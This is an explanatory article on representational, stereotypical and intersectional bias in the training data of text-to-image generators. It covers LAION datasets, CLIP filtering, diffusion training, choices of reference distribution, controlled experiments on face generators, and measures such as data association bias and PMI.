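# Representational, stereotypical and intersectional bias in the training data of image generators

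## How image generators learn from captioned pictures

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that produces a picture from a written prompt. Its developers train a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. The network learns from them what a dog, a sunset or a doctor looks like, including what kinds of people tend to appear as doctors. Researchers who study bias in training data ask which skews the pictures contain, how far those skews reappear in the model's output, and whom they hurt. The answers depend a good deal on how developers collect the pictures and how training uses them.

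### From web page to training pair

Image generators learn from image-text pairs, each made up of a picture and a piece of text that somebody attached to it. Web pages supply many of these pairs because the code for a picture can include "alt-text", a short description that appears if the picture fails to load and that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. Search engines also use alt-text to index pages, which gives site owners a reason to write it for the search engine. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images that had alt-text, 10.9% carried filler such as "blank".

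The best-documented collections come from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes its datasets openly. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted pictures with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about 400 million image-text pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used a similar method for *LAION-5B*, which contains 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. Both releases list web addresses and captions, so users have to download the pictures themselves. The LAION-5B team recommended the dataset for academic research only, although the developers of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, had already used subsets of it for training.

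Unfiltered image-text pairs from the web are too messy to train on directly. LAION's curators first discarded texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. They then applied a much stricter filter using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions. Each training step uses a batch of N pictures and their N captions (N was 32,768). One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs point apart. The match between a picture and a caption is scored by the cosine of the angle between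 their embeddings, and a higher score means a better match. After training, the two networks can score any new picture against any new text.

For LAION-5B, the CLIP-score cut-off was 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for the rest, and this step alone removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. This gives one model a lot of influence over the data, and CLIP learned its own associations from the web. Hong and colleagues repeated the step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a similar open collection, keeping the best-scoring 30%. They then ran face-analysis software on a sample that included about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more of these pictures male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after it, so women's share of the faces fell from about 41% to about 38%. The shift is modest, and Hong and colleagues cannot say whether CLIP scores pictures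 of women lower because they show women or because more of them come from sites with careless alt-text.

Much of the evidence on training data concerns LAION's datasets, because outsiders can inspect them. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most groups that rebuild or extend CLIP use LAION's datasets instead.

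### From noise to picture

CLIP is often also used inside the generator itself. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design. A text encoder, often the caption half of CLIP or a language model called T5, turns the prompt into embeddings. These guide a central network that builds a compressed version of the picture, which a third component expands to full size. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged, so the generator inherits whatever the encoder already associates with "doctor". A generator that combines CLIP's encoder with LAION's pictures therefore has two sources of bias, and only LAION's pictures are open to auditors.

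The central network is typically a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the version from which Stable Diffusion grew. Their method first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z. It then adds random noise ε to that grid, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing of the picture survives. The network receives the noisy grid z_t, the noise level t and the encoded caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of that guess:

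$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here y is the caption, τ is the text encoder, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and the average is over training pairs, noise levels and random draws of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise given the user's prompt, removes a little of that noise, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps. Some newer systems use flow matching, which learns a direct path from noise to picture. Smith and colleagues consider the sources of bias structurally identical in both designs.

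Many different nurses, men and women, could lie beneath the noise in a heavily noised picture captioned "a nurse at work". The guess with the smallest average squared error is an average over all of them, weighted by how common each is among training pictures with such a caption. If the network made this guess perfectly at every step, the finished pictures would show each kind of nurse as often as the training pictures do. In the usual notation, training fits p(x | y), the distribution of pictures x given a caption y. Nothing in the training formula refers to fairness or to the world outside the dataset.

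An underspecified prompt leaves an attribute open. "A photo of a nurse" gives no gender, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show some. The model fills these in based on the training pictures that had similar captions. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 36 papers, uses the term "default generation" for the simplest case, where the prompt is just "a person" or "a face" and the researcher counts who appears.

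Real networks fit the distribution of their training data imperfectly, and users usually run them with guidance, a setting that makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Faithful copying is therefore a baseline for comparison, which a particular model may not achieve. The condition y is also the caption, not the scene itself. If people write "male nurse" under pictures of men and just "nurse" under pictures of women, a model asked for "a nurse" can produce a smaller share of men than there is among the dataset's nurses, even if it copies its data faithfully.

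### Marginal, joint and conditional shares

Claims about who appears in a dataset are about shares, and it matters which share is meant. The invented counts below describe 1,000 pictures, each of one person who is either a doctor or a nurse.

| Perceived group | Doctors | Nurses | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White women | 90 | 250 | 340 |
| White men | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| South Asian women | 10 | 50 | 60 |
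| South Asian men | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A marginal share is the percentage of pictures with one attribute, regardless of their other attributes. Women make up 400 of the 1,000 pictures, or 40%, and South Asian people 300, or 30%. A joint share is the percentage with a particular combination of attributes, called a cell. South Asian women make up 60 pictures, or 6%. Joint shares can't be worked out from marginal shares alone. If gender and race were unrelated in these pictures, South Asian women would make up 12% (40% of 30%), twice their share in the table.

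A conditional share is calculated within one part of the data, such as the nurses. Women are 60% of the nurses and 20% of the doctors. The share of nurses who are women is easy to confuse with the share of women who are nurses, which is 75% (against 33% of men). If every caption read only "a doctor" or "a nurse", a model that copied this dataset perfectly would generate a woman 60% of the time for the prompt "a nurse".

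Whether 40% women is too few depends on the reference distribution, meaning the shares the data is compared with. It is ten percentage points below an equal split, but it might be about right compared with the staff list of a particular hospital. Smith and colleagues found that studies of image generators have used both equal shares and real-world statistics as the standard, so two auditors can get the same counts and still disagree about whether the data is biased.

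The row labels also need caution because they record perceived gender and race, which may differ from how a person identifies. Web pictures rarely come with a record of who is in them, so researchers label people by appearance, using human annotators or classifiers. The people in generated pictures are not real, so researchers can label only their perceived presentation. Wan and colleagues found that only 6 of the 36 papers they reviewed considered more than two genders.

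The choice of labelling method can change the results considerably. When Hong and colleagues searched captions for "black" and "white", the words mostly described clothes. They also checked their face-analysis software against a second method, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of photographs whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. That method labelled 3,070 pictures as male and 2,444 as female, or 26% more male than female pictures, compared with 42% more using the software. The gap widened after filtering under both methods, which is some reason to trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

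### Skews and harms

Writers in this field use "bias" to mean a skew in the training data, a skew in a model's outputs, or a harm to people. One can occur without another. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* that a perfectly measured and sampled dataset can still lead to a harmful model if the world it records is unjust. Conversely, Chien and Danks (2024) argue in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that a negative association with a group is not always morally wrong. For example, a model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately and help someone design better policy.

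A measured skew does not establish a harm without an argument about who is hurt and how, and researchers often leave that argument out. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that 32% gave no apparent ethical reason for the work. Smith and colleagues describe a similar confusion about image generators, and they use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the standard that someone thinks a model should meet.

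The most widely used division of the harms comes from a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from a group. A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group. In a keynote speech covered in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford illustrated allocative harm with a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women, and representational harm with Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Either harm can occur without the other. Chien and Danks imagine an applicant who gets a loan even though an algorithm marked her as a credit risk. She has lost no money, but she may come to think less of herself.

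Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, which an employer looking up an applicant might notice. Representational harm is the more immediate concern for image generators because they produce depictions. But a depiction does harm only if it affects somebody. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for language systems, defining the harm as the effect in the world and the output as the act that causes it.

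From here on, "representational imbalance" means that a group's share of the pictures differs from its share in the reference distribution. "Representational harm" is a much broader term. Crawford's list of its forms, as given in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), includes under-representation, stereotyping and denigration. A dataset with perfectly balanced counts can therefore still lead to representational harm, for instance if half its pictures show women and nearly all of those women are cleaning. Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for a sample that under-represents part of a population, so that the model works badly for that part, whereas Smith and colleagues use it for a skew in a generator's outputs.

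Representational imbalance, the first of three categories of data bias, is a gap between a group's share of the people in a dataset and its share in a stated reference distribution. Stereotypical association is a link in the data between a group and a role, trait or setting, so that the role, for example, is more common in pictures of that group than in pictures of others. Intersectional bias is a skew in a combination of attributes that doesn't show when each attribute is examined separately. The invented table has all three. Women are 40% of the people in it, which is an imbalance if the reference is equal shares. Nurses are far more common among the women than among the men, and there are half as many South Asian women as the separate shares of women and South Asian people would suggest.

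The categories come from different fields, and nobody designed them as parts of one scheme. Statisticians have long been concerned with imbalance, which they call sampling bias. Blodgett and colleagues recount that tests for stereotypes in language systems borrow from social psychology, particularly the Implicit Association Test of 1998. Work on combined attributes draws on Black feminist scholarship and Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 writing on intersectionality. The survey by Smith and colleagues sorts the biases of image generators into six types, which include representation and stereotyping as separate types but not intersectional bias.

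## Representational imbalance: who appears in the data and how often

Finding a representational imbalance takes a count of the people in a dataset and a target to hold the count against. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, put this into a formula, which they call data representation bias:

$$\text{RB} = \max_k \left|\, \pi_k - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[s_k] \,\right|$$

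For each picture in the dataset D, s_k is 1 if the picture shows someone from group k and 0 otherwise. The average of s_k over all the pictures is the group's actual share, and π_k is the target share chosen for the group. The formula takes the largest gap between these two shares across all groups. Groups can overlap, so one list might contain perceived women, perceived men and the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart for classifying skin colour.

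A group's share is a first-order statistic, meaning an average of one variable at a time. It measures how often women appear but not what they are doing. Suppose 1,000 pictures each show one person, 800 show men and 200 show women, and 10% of each group are doctors.

| Perceived gender | Doctors | Others | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Women | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

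If the target is equal shares, the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The dataset contains no stereotypical association, because women in it are as likely as men to be doctors. If the captions read "a doctor" for the doctors and "a person" for everyone else, a model that reproduced the proportions in the data would draw women 20% of the time for either prompt. Someone who tried only "a doctor" could easily mistake the overall shortage of women for a stereotype about doctors.

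Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Half the occupations, such as librarian and social worker, were historically associated with women. Occupational stereotypes alone should have skewed the pictures for that half towards women, yet face-analysis software labelled 57.6% of them male. A general surplus of men in the training data would explain this result, but so might something in the models, and the study can't distinguish between the two because it counted only outputs.

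The gap of 0.3 in the example depends on the target as much as on the pictures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) gives 39% as the real share of women among doctors, and with that target the gap falls to 0.19. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deliberately leave the target, π, open because the right value varies with the context, so a dataset's data representation bias is undefined until someone chooses a target.

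### Choosing the reference distribution

FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, illustrates how much the choice of target can change the result. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) paid annotators to label a random 1,000 of the faces. The annotators labelled 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The table below compares these shares with three possible targets. The US column uses Census Bureau figures for 2024, as given in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), and its "white" figure excludes Hispanic people.

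| Perceived race | FFHQ sample | Three equal groups | Seven equal groups | US population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 69% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 57.5% |
| Black | 4% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| Neither | 27% | 33.3% | 71.4% | 29.9% |
| Largest gap | | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Giving each group an equal share of the data requires no outside statistics, keeps small groups visible, and avoids turning the effects of past exclusion into a target. But the size of each share depends on how people are categorized. Maluleke and colleagues used three categories, whereas the face dataset FairFace has seven, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern. Moving from three groups to seven cuts the target for Black faces from a third to a seventh, and there is no factual basis for deciding which list is right.

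World population is a natural target for a product used in every country, and it doesn't favor any one country's demographics. Maluleke and colleagues consider 4% too low for Black faces even by that standard. But countries classify race differently, and FairFace's seven groups derive from US census categories. Any proportional target, worldwide or national, also allows a group that is 0.1% of the population to appear in only 0.1% of the pictures.

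The formula does little to reveal when such groups are underrepresented, because it reports only the largest gap in percentage points. In the US column, the largest gap is the 12-point surplus of white faces. The shortage of Black faces is only 9 points, even though they appear at about a third of their target rate. People outside the four largest census groups make up 3.4% of Americans, so leaving them all out of a dataset would produce a gap of just 0.034. Also dividing each group's share by its target would make shortages of small groups easier to see.

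National labour statistics cover only people at work, so they can supply a target for pictures of nurses but not for a whole dataset. The advantage of matching them is accuracy, since a user who asks for ten nurses would see roughly the mix of people who do the job. Models often miss this target, and Smith and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. The objection to using labour statistics is that the present workforce becomes the goal, including the effects of whatever discrimination shaped it.

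Employment statistics are also hard to use as benchmarks because one job title can cover several occupations. "Cleaner" might mean a janitor (29% of US janitors and building cleaners are women) or a hotel maid (89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners are), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. For "scientist" they used 48%, a figure that covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). The Stable Diffusion models showed women in 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. These shares are below all three figures for scientists, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 2 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark.

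Whether a model shows too many or too few women can depend on the target chosen. If women made up 45% of the doctors a model generated, that would be too many by the 39% figure and too few by equal shares. Actual models have often fallen below both targets or above both. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* cites a Bloomberg test in which 7% of Stable Diffusion's doctors were women, and reports 82% among the doctors and surgeons generated for its own study.

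A fourth approach lets the people who will use the pictures set the target. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, 2023) describes a tool that shows the gender, race and age of the people in a model's pictures and lets users change each group's share. In a study with 18 users, the tool helped them get pictures closer to their own view of the world. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses equal shares, the figures for a region or a custom target, and a language model rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin" in proportions that match the choice. Letting users choose makes sense for a clinic in Nairobi that wants pictures for its leaflets, for example. But users can also choose to leave people out, and one training set has to serve users with incompatible targets. This approach can therefore require, at most, that the training data contain enough pictures of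 every group to make any reasonable target reachable.

Even when people agree on a target, they still have to decide how large a gap from it is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that studies commonly name an ideal without setting a tolerance around it, so a developer can't tell from the studies' measurements whether a model passes.

### How groups go missing

People can appear in a training set only if someone photographs them and puts the picture online. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, summarises earlier studies that found mostly light skin in image-search results, advertising and collections of medical pictures. Hong and colleagues examined the filtering of DataComp, an open web collection, and found similar skews in the unfiltered data. They traced most of a sample of its pictures to websites hosted in the United States, although the location from which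 they looked up the sites may have inflated that count. English was the most common caption language, at 35.5%. Their CLIP-based method labelled the face as white in 66.8% of the pictures with a single face.

Filtering then changes these shares. If a group starts with share p, a fraction r of its pictures survives the filter, and a fraction R of all pictures survives, the group's new share is

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{r}{R}$$

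so a filter preserves the shares only if it removes every group's pictures at the same rate.

CLIP filtering removes some groups' data at higher rates than others'. It keeps 30% of DataComp's image-caption pairs overall but 48% of those with English captions, which would raise English from 35.5% of the captions to about 57% (35.5 × 48/30). The filter also removed captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" at higher rates than captions with other identity terms. Websites with non-Western country domains lost a larger share of their pictures than those with Western domains, and some of that difference remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest survival rate, so filtering gives extra weight to the people stock photographers choose as models.

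Hong and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the filter removes data at the highest rates from groups that are already rare. Their results for language fit this pattern, as do those for age, since pictures of women in their sixties were both rarer than pictures of men that age and more likely to be removed. Their results for race fit it poorly. The filter removed pictures grouped as Asian most often, but it removed pictures grouped as white more often than those grouped as Latino or Black.

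Filters meant to remove violent and sexual pictures can also skew who appears in the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes one case. The company had set the filters for its DALL·E 2 image generator to catch as much unwanted material as possible, even though this meant discarding many harmless pictures. It then trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, and the second drew men almost exclusively.

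To find out why, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suspected that its data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the filters might also be biased. It gave similar reasons a year later in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

The loss of captions looks too small to explain the change in the generated pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at the start, filtering would have reduced the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. Perhaps the filters removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model exaggerated a small change. It is hard to tell because OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures. OpenAI reduced the problem by giving more weight in training to pictures that resembled the discarded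 ones, after which the frequency of each word was within about 1% of its level before filtering.

### Experiments that control the shares

Whether a model reproduces the shares in its training data can be tested without agreeing on a target. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define bias as a group's share minus its ideal share. When they subtract the bias of the data from the bias of the output, the ideal cancels:

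$$(P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{ideal}}) - (P_{\text{data}} - P_{\text{ideal}}) = P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{data}}$$

The cleanest experiment on race used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an older design in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Maluleke and colleagues drew three sets of 12,000 faces from FairFace, with Black and white faces in ratios of 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80, and trained a GAN on each. Annotators then labeled 1,000 generated faces from each model. In all three cases, the racial split in the training data fell inside the 95% confidence interval around the split in the generated faces. Samples of 1,000 could miss a shift of two or three percentage points, but not a large one.

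In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) found that diffusion models amplified imbalances in their training data. They trained one model on 28,760 FairFace faces, of which 57.5% were white and the rest Black, and 66% of the faces it generated were white. The share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%. A model trained on FFHQ, where women are the majority, raised the share of women from 55.3% to 58%.

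Perera and Patel also trained diffusion models and GANs on balanced sets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 faces. The GANs generated nearly equal numbers of Black and white faces at every size, and nearly equal numbers of men and women when trained on more than 1,000 faces. The diffusion models generated far more white faces than Black ones, especially when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 faces. Their gender skew was erratic. For example, those trained on FFHQ faces generated more women at 300 and 10,000 pictures but more men at 1,000. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) also reports that a diffusion model trained on equal numbers of men and women generated more men.

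Later work by Zhang and colleagues makes it unlikely that these results come from a flaw in diffusion itself, the method most image generators rely on. They trained diffusion models on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes, generated 10,000 faces, and ran the same classifier on the real and generated pictures. For attributes classed as clear-cut, including "male" and "eyeglasses", the share of faces with each attribute differed between the two sets by an average of only 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that come in degrees, such as "young" or "smiling", the average difference was 3.25 points.

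Part of that larger figure comes from the classifier. Many faces are borderline cases of "young", so a slight change in how the model draws faces changes the classifier's label for many of them. Few faces are borderline for "eyeglasses". A reported shift in age or skin tone is therefore less trustworthy than the same shift in an attribute with few borderline cases.

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results about which design is better, since the GAN that Zhang and colleagues tested changed the shares more than their large diffusion model did. A likely explanation is that some models had learned better than others. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of quality, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. With 10,000 racially balanced faces, Perera and Patel's diffusion model scored 97 for white faces and 89 for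 Black faces, against 18 and 17 for the GAN. Their diffusion models were poor at drawing faces, and poor models may also get the proportions wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found bigger shifts in a small diffusion model than in a large one.

So a well-trained model reproduces the share of each group in its data with little change, at least when nothing else steers it. These face generators used neither written prompts nor guidance. Text-to-image models use both, and either can change who appears.

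### Low shares, defaults and badly drawn people

Studies often conflate three problems under the term "under-representation". A group can make up a small share of the training data, a model can default to nearly the same kind of person whenever the prompt doesn't specify one, and a model can draw some groups badly.

Recent commercial models have very strong defaults. Balestrio tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 with four prompts that give no hint of gender or race, collecting 400 pictures per prompt from each. Software labelled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white. Among Gemini's 1,600 pictures it found no one Black and no one Asian. The race labels may overstate the uniformity, because a separate measurement of skin colour found a fair number of medium tones in Gemini's pictures. On gender the two models went in opposite directions:

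| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

No single share of women in the training data could produce both 0.8% and 72.5%. Captions probably contribute to the difference. Balestrio recounts a finding that CLIP tends to label white and male faces simply "person" and to mention race or gender for everyone else. If captions follow the same pattern, a group can be common in the data and still rarely appear when a user asks for "a person".

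The gender a model draws by default does not reveal who is in its training data. Gemini tends to draw women, but the DataComp dataset contains more men than women. If Google's training data resembles DataComp, Gemini's tendency must come from somewhere else, perhaps from later training. This tendency is also unusual. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) tested five models on a wide range of everyday prompts, including 1,405 about activities, and found that they tended to draw more men.

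Bad drawing has a more direct link to low shares, which follows from the way training works. The total error that training tries to reduce is an average over all pictures, so it splits up by group:

$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

Here p_g is a group's share of the data and L_g is the average error on its pictures. If a group makes up 1% of the data and its pictures are about as hard as the rest, halving the error on them lowers the total error by only 0.5%. A slight improvement on a common group can lower it more. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes diffusion models' poor results on rare kinds of picture to this effect, although it uses "minority" for anything unusual in the data, not only social groups.

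*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reproduces the effect on a small scale, with a model trained on 10,000 points on a plane, split between two classes either equally or 99 to 1. After training on the unequal set, the model put some of the points it generated for the rare class in the wrong place. Without a class label, it also moved straight toward the common class by default, whereas after balanced training it had moved toward the area between the two. *PoGDiff* (2025) describes a similar problem in text-to-image models fine-tuned on photographs of particular people, which often fail to draw accurately those who have few photographs.

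The number of pictures matters as well as the share. In Perera and Patel's racially balanced sets, Black faces were always half the total, but the GAN's FID for them improved from 122 with 300 training pictures to 17 with 10,000. A group with 1% of the English pairs in LAION-5B would have 23 million pictures, probably enough for a model to draw its members well, even if they seldom appear when the prompt doesn't mention them. Equal shares do not guarantee equal quality either. Perera and Patel's diffusion models scored better on white faces than on Black faces at every size of balanced set except the largest.

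Maluleke and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they asked people to judge quality. Annotators made 54,000 comparisons between pairs of generated faces, picking the one that looked more fake. After adjustment for how many white faces each model produced, 62% of the 25 best white faces came from the model trained on 80% white faces, and none came from the model trained on 20%. For Black faces, 57% of the 25 best came from the model with the most Black faces in its training data, but across the full ranking their quality hardly changed with the share of Black faces in that data. Annotators also rated white faces higher whatever the training mix. With real photographs, they preferred the white face 55.2% of the time, so some of the apparent gap in quality may come from the original photographs or from the annotators.

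## Stereotypical association: what each group is shown with

A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still show most of its doctors as men. Counting the people in each group won't reveal this, because an association involves two variables at once: who is in the picture, and what else the picture shows. Statistics of this kind are second-order. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use one that they call data association bias:

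$$\text{AB} = \max_{k,\,r} \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y_r \mid s_k = 0] \,\right|$$

As in the formula for representation, s_k is 1 for a picture of someone from group k and 0 otherwise. The new variable, y_r, is 1 if the picture shows role r, such as doctor. The formula compares how common the role is inside the group with how common it is outside, and takes the largest difference across all groups and roles. It extends demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires a classifier to assign each label at the same rate to every group.

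Suppose 1,000 pictures each show one person, half of them men and half women, and 80 of the 100 doctors are men.

| Perceived gender | Doctors | Others | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Women | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In this dataset, 16% of the men and 4% of the women are doctors, so the data association bias is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the target is equal shares of men and women, the dataset has no representational imbalance. With the same target, the dataset of 800 men and 200 women, in which 10% of each group are doctors, has a representational imbalance of 0.3 and a data association bias of zero.

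Both datasets nevertheless contain 80 male doctors and 20 female ones. A model that copied either of them faithfully would draw a woman 20% of the time for "a doctor", so this prompt alone can't tell an auditor which kind of bias the data has. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{doctor}) = \frac{P(\text{doctor} \mid \text{woman})\; P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{doctor})}$$

An association lowers the first factor in the numerator, and a shortage of women lowers the second. The result is 0.2 in both the balanced dataset (0.04 × 0.5 / 0.1) and the unequal one (0.1 × 0.2 / 0.1).

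A second prompt can help tell the two datasets apart. If everyone who isn't a doctor has the caption "a person", that prompt produces 20% women from the unequal dataset but 53% (480 of 900) from the balanced one. In the balanced case, the drop from 53% to 20% for doctors reveals the association. With real models, the result depends heavily on the comparison prompt. In Balestri's test, GPT Image 1.5 produced almost no women for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". A model that produced 20% women as doctors could therefore seem to associate the job with women if compared with the first prompt, or with men if compared with the second.

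Data association bias also has trouble with rare roles. If 0.2% of the men in a balanced dataset are judges and none of the women are, the difference is only 0.002, even though every judge is a man. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists use to find words that tend to occur together, is based on a ratio instead:

$$\text{PMI}(g, r) = \log_2 \frac{P(g, r)}{P(g)\,P(r)}$$

The numerator is the share of pictures that show both group g and role r, and the denominator is the share expected if the two were unrelated. PMI is zero for unrelated pairs and positive for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. For men and doctors in the balanced dataset, the ratio is 0.08 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 1.6, so the PMI is 0.68. For women and doctors it is −1.32. In the unequal dataset, both PMIs are zero. The all-male judges get a PMI of 1, higher than the doctors. A role that appears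 in only one picture would also get a PMI of 1 if that picture showed a man, so a list sorted by PMI can have chance results at the top.

### When an association is a stereotype

Neither measure distinguishes stereotypes from other associations. One well-developed account of the difference comes from economics. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, argue that a stereotype typically exaggerates a real difference between groups. They build on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people treat a trait as typical of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if few members have it. The measure of this is another ratio:

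$$R(t, G, -G) = \frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid -G)}$$

Here t is a trait, G is the group and −G is the group that people compare it with. Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, and people then overestimate how common they are. For instance, people picture Floridians as old because the over-65s are the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest bracket is ages 19 to 44. People similarly associate red hair with the Irish, though only about 10% of Irish people have it.

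In the balanced dataset, the ratio for men and doctors is 0.16 / 0.04 = 4. Someone who learned from those pictures to assume that men are doctors would have noticed a real difference between men and women, but would be wrong about 84% of the men. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio, 2, is the difference between the men's PMI and the women's.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the account in a laboratory, using groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the group shown next to a given group, participants' estimates about the given group shifted towards whatever now distinguished it. In surveys about American politics, people exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, as the account predicts. The evidence on race and gender is more mixed. Many of the studies Bordalo and colleagues cite found that people's beliefs were roughly accurate, while others found exaggeration or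 underestimation.

On this account, an association in a picture dataset can be compared with the same association in the world. Web pictures may already exaggerate somewhat, because people choose what to photograph and publish. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, summarise a 2015 study of image search that found a small distortion, in which a job with 50% women would be expected to have about 45% women in its search results. Many associations have no real-world figure for comparison. No labour statistic covers "an attractive person", for example, so nobody can say how much a dataset exaggerates the link between attractiveness and a particular group.

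The account also doesn't settle whether an association is harmful. Nearly everyone with a beard in a photo collection is a man, but this reflects reality and harms nobody. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) used facial hair as a cue for labelling generated people male. Removing every association with gender would also make a model less useful. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that such a model might not be able to tell "father" from "mother" in a caption.

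An accurate association can still do harm, though. According to the US figures that Gupta and Brown used, 4% of construction workers are women. If a model matched this exactly and a school put ten of its pictures of construction workers in a careers leaflet, the chance that none showed a woman would be about two in three. Naik and Nushi similarly argue that a model that matches labour statistics isn't making matters worse, but that the workforce is itself skewed.

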